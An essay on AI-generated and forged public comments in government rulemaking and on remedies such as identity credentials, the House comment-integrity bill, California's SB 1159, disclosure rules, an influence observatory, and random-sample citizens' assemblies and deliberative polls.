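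Issuers would gain considerable power. A hostile government could refuse credentials to its critics or find reasons to revoke them. An issuer could also make credentials for people who don't exist, and the privacy that protects real holders would make the fake credentials hard to find. Auditors could compare the number of credentials with the population, but they would not notice 136 extra credentials in a state of two million people.

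Adler and colleagues recommended having several issuers, which would reduce the power of each. But someone who got a credential from each of five issuers could comment five times unless the issuers compared their records, which would weaken privacy.

Advocates reply that the realistic alternative may be worse, because websites full of bots will start asking users for passports. Schroeder and colleagues themselves count stronger proof of origin among the most promising defences. They suggest letting people post anonymously once an issuer has verified them, with repeat checks to catch hijacked accounts. An issuer could accept a sworn statement from a doctor or social worker for people without documents. An agency could also make credentials optional and report verified and unverified comments separately.

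The optional version seems best for comment periods, because an agency can use a good argument no matter who sends it. It would do less to protect people without credentials when officials count supporters. A legislator who sees 800 verified letters and 200 unverified ones may ignore the 200, some of which would come from the people who already have the least influence.

### Federal advice and the House bill

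Federal agencies already have some sensible advice that doesn't depend on new technology. In a nonbinding 2021 recommendation, the Administrative Conference of the United States said agencies should use software to group duplicate comments and let people ask, even after the deadline, to have their names removed from comments they did not send. An agency that removes a comment or flags it as falsely attributed should say so publicly. A removal request would help someone like Dawn Martinez, the Albuquerque resident whose name appeared on a Project Jupiter letter, but only after she had found the letter.

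A bill in Congress would make some checks compulsory. Representative Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the Comment Integrity and Management Act (H.R. 9643) in July 2026. The version that James Comer, the chair of the House Oversight Committee, offered at the committee's meeting that month, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), would set these duties and deadlines:

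- Agencies must verify, "to the greatest extent possible", that a human being submitted each electronic comment.
- They must try to identify mass comments and label any copies they publish.
- The White House budget office must issue guidance within 240 days of the bill becoming law, and each agency must adopt a policy on mass and computer-generated comments within a year.
- Agencies must update their websites within 18 months.
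- GAO must report within two years on how common computer-generated comments are, how they affect rulemaking, and how common they will probably be five years later.

The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) also let agencies post one sample of a mass comment with a count of the copies. Comer's version left this out, which helps anyone looking for fraud, because people can't find their own names on letters the agency never posted.

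Neither version deals with comments sent in a real person's name without consent. A canvasser who types in a shopper's details would pass the required test because the canvasser is human. A company that had AI write 500 different comments might also avoid the "mass comment" label, which covers only "identical, or substantively identical" comments. Agencies could, however, interpret "substantively identical" broadly.

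The definition of a computer-generated comment creates the opposite problem. It covers any comment whose substance comes primarily from software, so it could include an objection that a shop owner asked a chatbot to write after having it explain the rule. The bill has a provision stating that it does not affect how agencies consider mass comments, but it has no such provision for computer-generated ones. An agency could write a policy that gives the shop owner's comment less weight, though the Administrative Procedure Act would still require the agency to consider any relevant point in it.

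Comer said in the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026) that the bill would give agencies the flexibility they need to manage electronic comments. Higgins said he had changed it to meet the minority's concerns and that "no one should oppose this bill". The committee approved it on 22 July by 24 votes to 19. Only Republicans voted for it and only Democrats voted against it, according to Legis1, a service that tracks votes in Congress. The bill will lapse in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

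### California's definition of a person

California has gone further with a law, Senate Bill 1159, that excludes AI systems from the people whom public bodies must hear or answer. GovBuddy's *Senate Bill No. 1159* (2026) shows that the governor approved it on 30 September. It should take effect on 1 January 2027, like most new Californian laws. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records that it passed by 74 votes to 0 in the Assembly and 37 to 0 in the Senate.

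The law changes definitions in several other laws, including those on public records, open meetings, rulemaking and environmental review. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) summarises an early version that also covered the Political Reform Act, the state's law on lobbying and campaign finance. The final law does not amend any section of that act.

Senator Christopher Cabaldon, who wrote the bill, said in a California Senate press release that it would protect residents from "special interest groups armed with expensive bot armies". Local governments and environmental groups supported it. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, objected that the bill put up barriers to participation without doing much about fraud. The committee proposed amendments to protect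 a person's own use of AI.

The objectors have a good point about fraud. The forged emails to the Bay Area's air board carried the names of real residents, so a rule that AI is not a person would not by itself have exposed them. An official would still have had to find out that the residents had not sent them. The law seems more useful against openly automated participation, such as an AI agent that files 5,000 requests for public records. If a city clerk had to answer each one as if a resident had sent it, the clerk would have little time for requests from residents.

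### Prosecution and disclosure

Forging a comment can already be illegal. Bowling reports that New Mexico's attorney general is considering whether the conduct in the Project Jupiter docket broke criminal laws, and has asked the developers and their consultants and vendors to preserve their records. Parajón called the comment in her name "impersonation of a government official". In California, 22 state and local officials asked the attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate the two campaigns against air pollution rules, according to *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, a Sierra Club press release published by CleanTechnica.

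Laws on identity theft and impersonation mostly protect real people. California, for example, makes it a crime to impersonate an actual person online in order to harm or defraud someone. A prosecutor would have to prove that purpose, and the law would not apply to a forger who invented every name. Stricter prosecution for using stolen names would give careful forgers another reason to invent names, which are already harder to detect. Prosecution therefore works best alongside a check that participants are real people.

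Past penalties were small. New York's attorney general settled with six of the marketing firms behind the fake net neutrality comments for a total of about $5 million, or roughly 60 cents for each comment the firms falsified. The last settlements came six years after the fraud. A company planning a similar campaign could treat such a penalty as an ordinary business expense, although public exposure might cost it more.

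Disclosure rules would cover the many campaigns that use real people but hide the sponsor. US federal lobbying law requires lobbyists to report their own contacts with officials, but it generally does not cover spending to persuade the public to contact officials. Since 2019, California has required some bots to identify themselves, but only when they mislead people to sell something or influence a vote in an election. That law probably does not cover a bot that persuades residents to write to an air board.

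A rule could require comment campaigns to report who paid for them, how much, and which firms did the work. Complying would cost little. New Mexicans learned from an Oracle disclosure that a single consulting firm received $3.44 million for promoting Project Jupiter. Small groups could fairly complain about the paperwork and the exposure of their donors, so the rule should apply only above a spending threshold, perhaps $50,000. Forgers already breaking the law would presumably ignore it, but the contractors' records would give investigators a place to start.

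### Account bans and an influence observatory

AI developers can close the accounts of people who use their models to fake participation. When OpenAI banned the China-linked accounts, it also published what it had learned from their operators' instructions. These findings were probably more valuable than the bans, because anyone can open a new account and investigators rarely get to read a campaign's work reports.

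Account bans have little effect on people who run open-weight models on their own computers, because the developer has no account to close. Forgers also don't need the newest model, since readers already could not tell GPT-2's Medicaid comments from people's in 2019. Restrictions on future models would not remove the ones people have already downloaded.

Developers also have an interest in AI policy, so a company might find it easier to ban a foreign campaign against data centres than an American one that supports the company's position on regulation. There is no evidence that any company has favoured a campaign in this way, but outsiders can't check because only the company sees the accounts it decided not to ban.

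Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory" to provide some of that outside scrutiny. In this network, universities, nonprofits and international bodies would agree on standards of evidence, study limited data from platforms without exposing users' identities, and publish verified reports of influence campaigns. Journalists and whistleblowers would contribute, and regulators could use the reports when deciding whether to impose penalties. An impartial international body could investigate severe cases that cross borders.

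An observatory would handle open-weight models better than developers do, because it would study what accounts do on a platform, whichever model they use. It could also have settled some of the argument over the 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts on X by reporting how many people saw their posts. An official who heard that foreign bots were behind the opposition to a data centre could check the claim with the observatory.

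An observatory would depend on platforms for data. Schroeder and colleagues say that platforms may resist because fake accounts can inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising money. They suggest making compliance a condition of access to advertising markets and app stores, but warn that a government could use badly designed rules to punish platforms selectively. The Stanford group that used to publish such research closed under political pressure, so an observatory would need money from several countries to survive a hostile government in any one of them.

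The proposal is mostly about social media. To help with fake comments, the observatory would also need records from agencies, including internet addresses and arrival times. Many agencies would hesitate to share these, for good privacy reasons. Agencies could instead run an agreed set of tests themselves and publish only the totals, such as the number of comments from addresses that sent more than 100.

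## Consulting a random sample instead of whoever turns up

All these checks apply to people who have chosen to take part. An organiser can avoid most of that checking by selecting participants at random, as pollsters do for a probability sample, because someone who invents 10,000 people then can't sign them up.

Suppose 30% of the public supports an AI rule, and so do 30% of the 1,000 real people who answer an open consultation. Adding 10,000 fake supporters would raise apparent support to 94%. If the organiser instead draws 1,000 people from a population register and all of them reply, measured support will probably be within three percentage points of 30%, however many fake supporters someone creates.

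The forger could try to add fake people to the register. If everyone replied, adding 10,000 of them to a million real residents would raise measured support only to about 31%. If every fake person replied but only one in ten real people did, it would rise to 36%. A low response rate therefore makes a random sample easier to corrupt, although putting invented residents on an official register and collecting their post is much harder than filling in a web form.

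A campaign would gain very little by recruiting real people to get into a random sample. In 2026 North Rhine-Westphalia, a German state of about 18 million people, invited 5,000 randomly chosen residents to a citizens' assembly, and 376 applied for its 78 seats, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot*. A campaign with 10,000 loyal supporters in the state could have expected about three invitations and less than one seat.

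### A poll that one in ten people answered

Switzerland's Federal Statistical Office randomly selected 7,000 addresses in the country's French-speaking regions for a 2025 survey on AI. The organiser, a research centre at the technical university EPFL, received 734 replies. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 70% of respondents wanted public authorities to regulate AI development strictly and 12% disagreed. Only 10% had much trust in technology companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

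The margin of error on the 70% is about three points, but it covers only chance variation in who was sampled, and nine in ten people didn't answer. The majority for strict regulation would disappear only if fewer than 48% of those who didn't answer wanted it. The centre thinks the technical subject put off some people who felt unfamiliar with AI. It isn't obvious that they would be much keener on leaving it unregulated, but their views are unknown.

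Even a perfect poll can record opinions that people have barely thought about. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* cites the economist Anthony Downs's idea of "rational ignorance," which holds that studying a subject is hardly worth the time because one person's view has so little effect on policy. In the Swiss survey, 27% didn't know who should be mainly responsible for governing AI, nearly as many as the 31% who chose the Swiss government.

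### Citizens' assemblies on AI

A citizens' assembly gives people that time. The organiser picks members by lot so that the group resembles the population, and the members hear from experts, discuss the subject and write recommendations. At least three assemblies have recently considered AI.

| | French-speaking Switzerland | Snohomish County, Washington | North Rhine-Westphalia |
|---|---|---|---|
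| Invitations | 7,000, with the survey | 15,000 letters | 5,000 |
| Members | 40 | 40 chosen, 29 finished | 78 |
| Length | Four days | Three weekends | Eight days |
| Organiser | University centre | Nonprofit, with the council's support | State parliament |
| Official response | None reported | Council recognised the work | Debate and committee review planned |

The Swiss figures show how people who accept can differ from those invited. Of the 734 who answered the survey, 177 were willing to attend for four days. Graduates made up 44% of the respondents but 49% of the volunteers, and the share of people on the political right fell from 11% to 7%. The organisers adjusted the draw to compensate, and graduates made up 37.5% of the final group. They could not adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a strong dislike of meetings.

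The Swiss members made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI users' conduct, and a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. The centre calls the proposals a "working basis" for further reflection, so no one is obliged to act on them.

Snohomish County, near Seattle, held the first American civic assembly on AI, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. The league's subsidiary, Civic Genius, ran it. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that five foundations paid for the project and that members received $500 for about 40 hours. Stipends for the 29 who finished would have come to $14,500, presumably a small part of the total, which also covered facilitators and 15,000 letters.

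Each recommendation needed 80% of the vote, and 35 passed. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports members wanted county staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, and wanted humans to make all final decisions. A proposal that the county use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace whole departments or job classes, got 79%. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 votes, one short of passing, so another 29 residents could easily have decided differently.

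Council members said they would consider turning the recommendations into law. In July the council recognised the assembly's work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*), but the council is still free to ignore all 35 recommendations.

The German assembly had a more direct route to legislators because the state parliament had asked for it to be held. The assembly's members proposed wider use of robots in nursing homes and an AI chatbot, backed by local human advisers, to answer questions about long-term care. They presented their report in June for debate in the full parliament and then discussion in committee.

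Assemblies can have more force when a public vote follows. The Irish assemblies on marriage equality and abortion led to successful referendums (Fortune, 2023). An Irish citizens' jury of 24 people on AI in healthcare recommended strong legislation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). A jury's advice on medical software is unlikely to lead to a referendum, so its influence depends on whether ministers agree.

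### Deliberative polls

A deliberative poll also informs a random sample, but it measures opinions instead of asking the group to agree on recommendations. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which developed the method, first has a representative sample complete a confidential survey. Participants then receive briefing materials, discuss them in randomly assigned small groups, question experts and complete another confidential survey. A control group that skips the discussions helps show whether they changed participants' opinions.

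In October 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on Colorado's law about AI systems that make decisions in areas such as housing and healthcare. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The national group was large enough to give a rough picture of opinion, but the Colorado group was too small, because a simple comparison of 52 people with 67 would reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more. Comparing each person's answers before and after the deliberation would detect smaller differences.

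The poll was at most one influence on the law. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that a working group formed by the governor proposed the changes the following March.

Companies have used the method too. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum on AI agents that involved six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, and 503 people from the United States and India. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but became more open to these uses if a person had to approve the final action. The companies made no binding commitments. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", which suggests that the company took them as support for what it was already doing.

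In 2024, Taiwan's government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, and about 450 people discussed deepfake advertising scams online. That July, legislators passed a law requiring large platforms to verify who buys their advertisements. The government already wanted to act against the scams, so the discussions probably influenced the details of the law more than whether it passed.

### Who chooses the question

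Random selection stops a forger from adding participants, but an organiser can still influence the result by choosing the question. The German assembly had to consider how digital progress and AI could support a self-determined life in old age. Members who thought AI had no place in care would have struggled to answer that question. Likewise, officials learn little from a forum on how AI agents should behave about whether companies should need a licence to sell them.

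In Snohomish County, Jessica Rhodes, a school behavioural specialist, complained that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centres. The facilitators said they had to focus on what the county controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the organisers eventually agreed to print them as an appendix. Members also couldn't question county employees about how they used AI, because the county executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence.

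Briefings can have a similar effect. The Swiss members viewed AI more favourably after four days at a university AI centre, where the centre's own professor gave the main talks. Their views may have changed simply because they learned something, and they rated the organisers as very neutral. But people new to a subject can't easily tell what a briefing has left out. A committee of outside advisers vetted the materials for Meta's forum on AI, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024). Such vetting is a useful safeguard if the company doesn't choose the advisers.

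Real participants can also let AI answer for them. Random selection doesn't stop someone who gets a survey letter from pasting the questions into a chatbot. Meeting in person mostly prevents this. The Swiss members discussed AI without using it, according to their report. Online groups are harder to protect because a member can keep a chatbot open in another window.

An assembly is also small enough for lobbyists to approach each member. A company that could never persuade a whole county might try to persuade 29 people between weekend sessions, so organisers have good reason to keep members' names private until the final vote.

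### Drawing a sample from volunteers

Some exercises that call themselves representative do not start with a random sample. In May 2026 California asked all residents for their views on AI and work through its online programme, Engaged California. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) described a smaller group, "reflective of the California workforce", that would later join live discussions. But the state chose whom to invite to that group from people who had already signed up, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI*.

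Forgers can exploit a process that selects participants from people who sign up. Suppose 1,000 real people and 10,000 fakes sign up, and the state picks 100 to match the workforce. About 91 of the 100 would be fake, because the forger can give the fakes whatever ages and jobs the state is looking for. Live discussion would then expose most of the fakes, since somebody has to turn up and talk. Nothing suggests that anyone tried this in California, but inviting people from randomly chosen addresses would have prevented it.

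*Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), published by Newsroom America from a state announcement, lists the three themes with the strongest support: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. The state says the results will "help guide" policy. The results are believable, but they came from people who chose to take part, so they don't show how many Californians agree.

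### What a random sample would miss

A government that consulted only random samples would lose most of the expertise it gets from open comments. If one adult in 10,000 understands how to audit lending software, a 40-person assembly has a 0.4% chance of including one. Even a poll of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance. Organisers can invite experts to speak, but they have to know whom to invite. With an open docket, an engineer nobody at the agency had heard of sometimes comments.

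A random sample can also leave out small minorities or give them little weight. If a rule would seriously harm 1% of the population, a 40-person assembly has about a two in three chance of including none of them. A poll of 1,000 would include about ten, whose objections would barely change the result. In an open comment period, anyone affected can explain the harm in detail, and an American agency that ignores a significant objection risks losing in court.

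Open comment also lets people raise a problem that officials didn't ask about. Rhodes got data centres into an appendix only because the facilitators gave way, and someone the organiser never picked would have had no chance to object. It therefore makes sense to use a random sample to find out how many people hold a view, and an open docket to find out what officials have missed. Government Technology reports that Engaged California's managers likewise mean it to supplement existing methods, not replace them.

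### Keeping the docket open during a flood

An agency can keep its docket open and judge each comment by its reasons, ignoring how many there are. That deals with form letters, but a forger could send 10,000 different comments of 8,000 words each, which would cost about $55 to write at the GPT-6 Luna price. One employee reading 250 words a minute would need more than 5,300 hours to read them, or over two and a half years of work.

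If officials read a random 500 comments, they would learn roughly what the pile contained, but they would have a 95% chance of missing a good point that only one person had made. To find such points, they would need software to group the arguments, though AI summaries might leave some out. Grouping should help a lot, because the number of different objections to a rule is limited.

False evidence is a bigger problem than repeated arguments. If 300 people write that lending software refused them a loan, the agency could pick ten at random and ask for proof, such as a refusal letter that the lender can confirm. If a third of the 300 were invented, the chance that all ten picks were real would be less than 2%. An agency that can't check every comment can still detect fabrication on this scale, but it would then have to decide what to do with the other 290.

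In-person hearings are the safest of the open methods. Invented people can't attend, and a six-hour hearing has time for only 120 speakers at three minutes each. A campaign could still fill every slot for $12,000 by paying people $100 each to read AI-written speeches. The greater drawback is that the people who attend may not represent the public. Mackey Guenther, who used to collect residents' feedback for a city in Snohomish County, told KNKX that retired homeowners are often overrepresented at such events and young working families are often absent.

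Online deliberation lets more people attend. On Stanford's AI-assisted platform, software manages the speaking queue in small video groups and encourages quiet members to talk. If the organiser invites people at random, fake participants can't join in large numbers. If anyone can join, the live discussion makes each person harder to fake, but convincing video avatars could make it easier again. An open text forum has no such protection, so 10,000 articulate AI accounts could outtalk the real members.

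### Using AI to bring more people in

Advocates of AI in public participation argue that existing methods already exclude people. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) summarises the linguist Serge Sharoff's view that deliberation favours those who know the right vocabulary and forms of argument. AI could explain official documents and help people turn everyday experience into an argument that officials recognise.

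Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, adds translation, moderation and summaries to the list of uses, but says this potential "remains largely unrealized". Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern such tools. The article comes from Carnegie California, a partner in Engaged California, so Weinberg is not an opponent of the tools.

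The best-known trial had encouraging results for one of these uses. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, who discussed divisive policy questions in small groups. Each member wrote an opinion, a language model drafted a statement meant to win the whole group's support, the members criticised it, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. The human mediators were not professionals, so a skilled facilitator might have done better.

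The researchers had recruited and paid the participants, however, so the trial shows that AI can help people agree once they are taking part, not that it attracts people who would otherwise stay away. The AI writing tool on the petition site Change.org was a closer test of whether AI attracts more people, and participation there did not rise.
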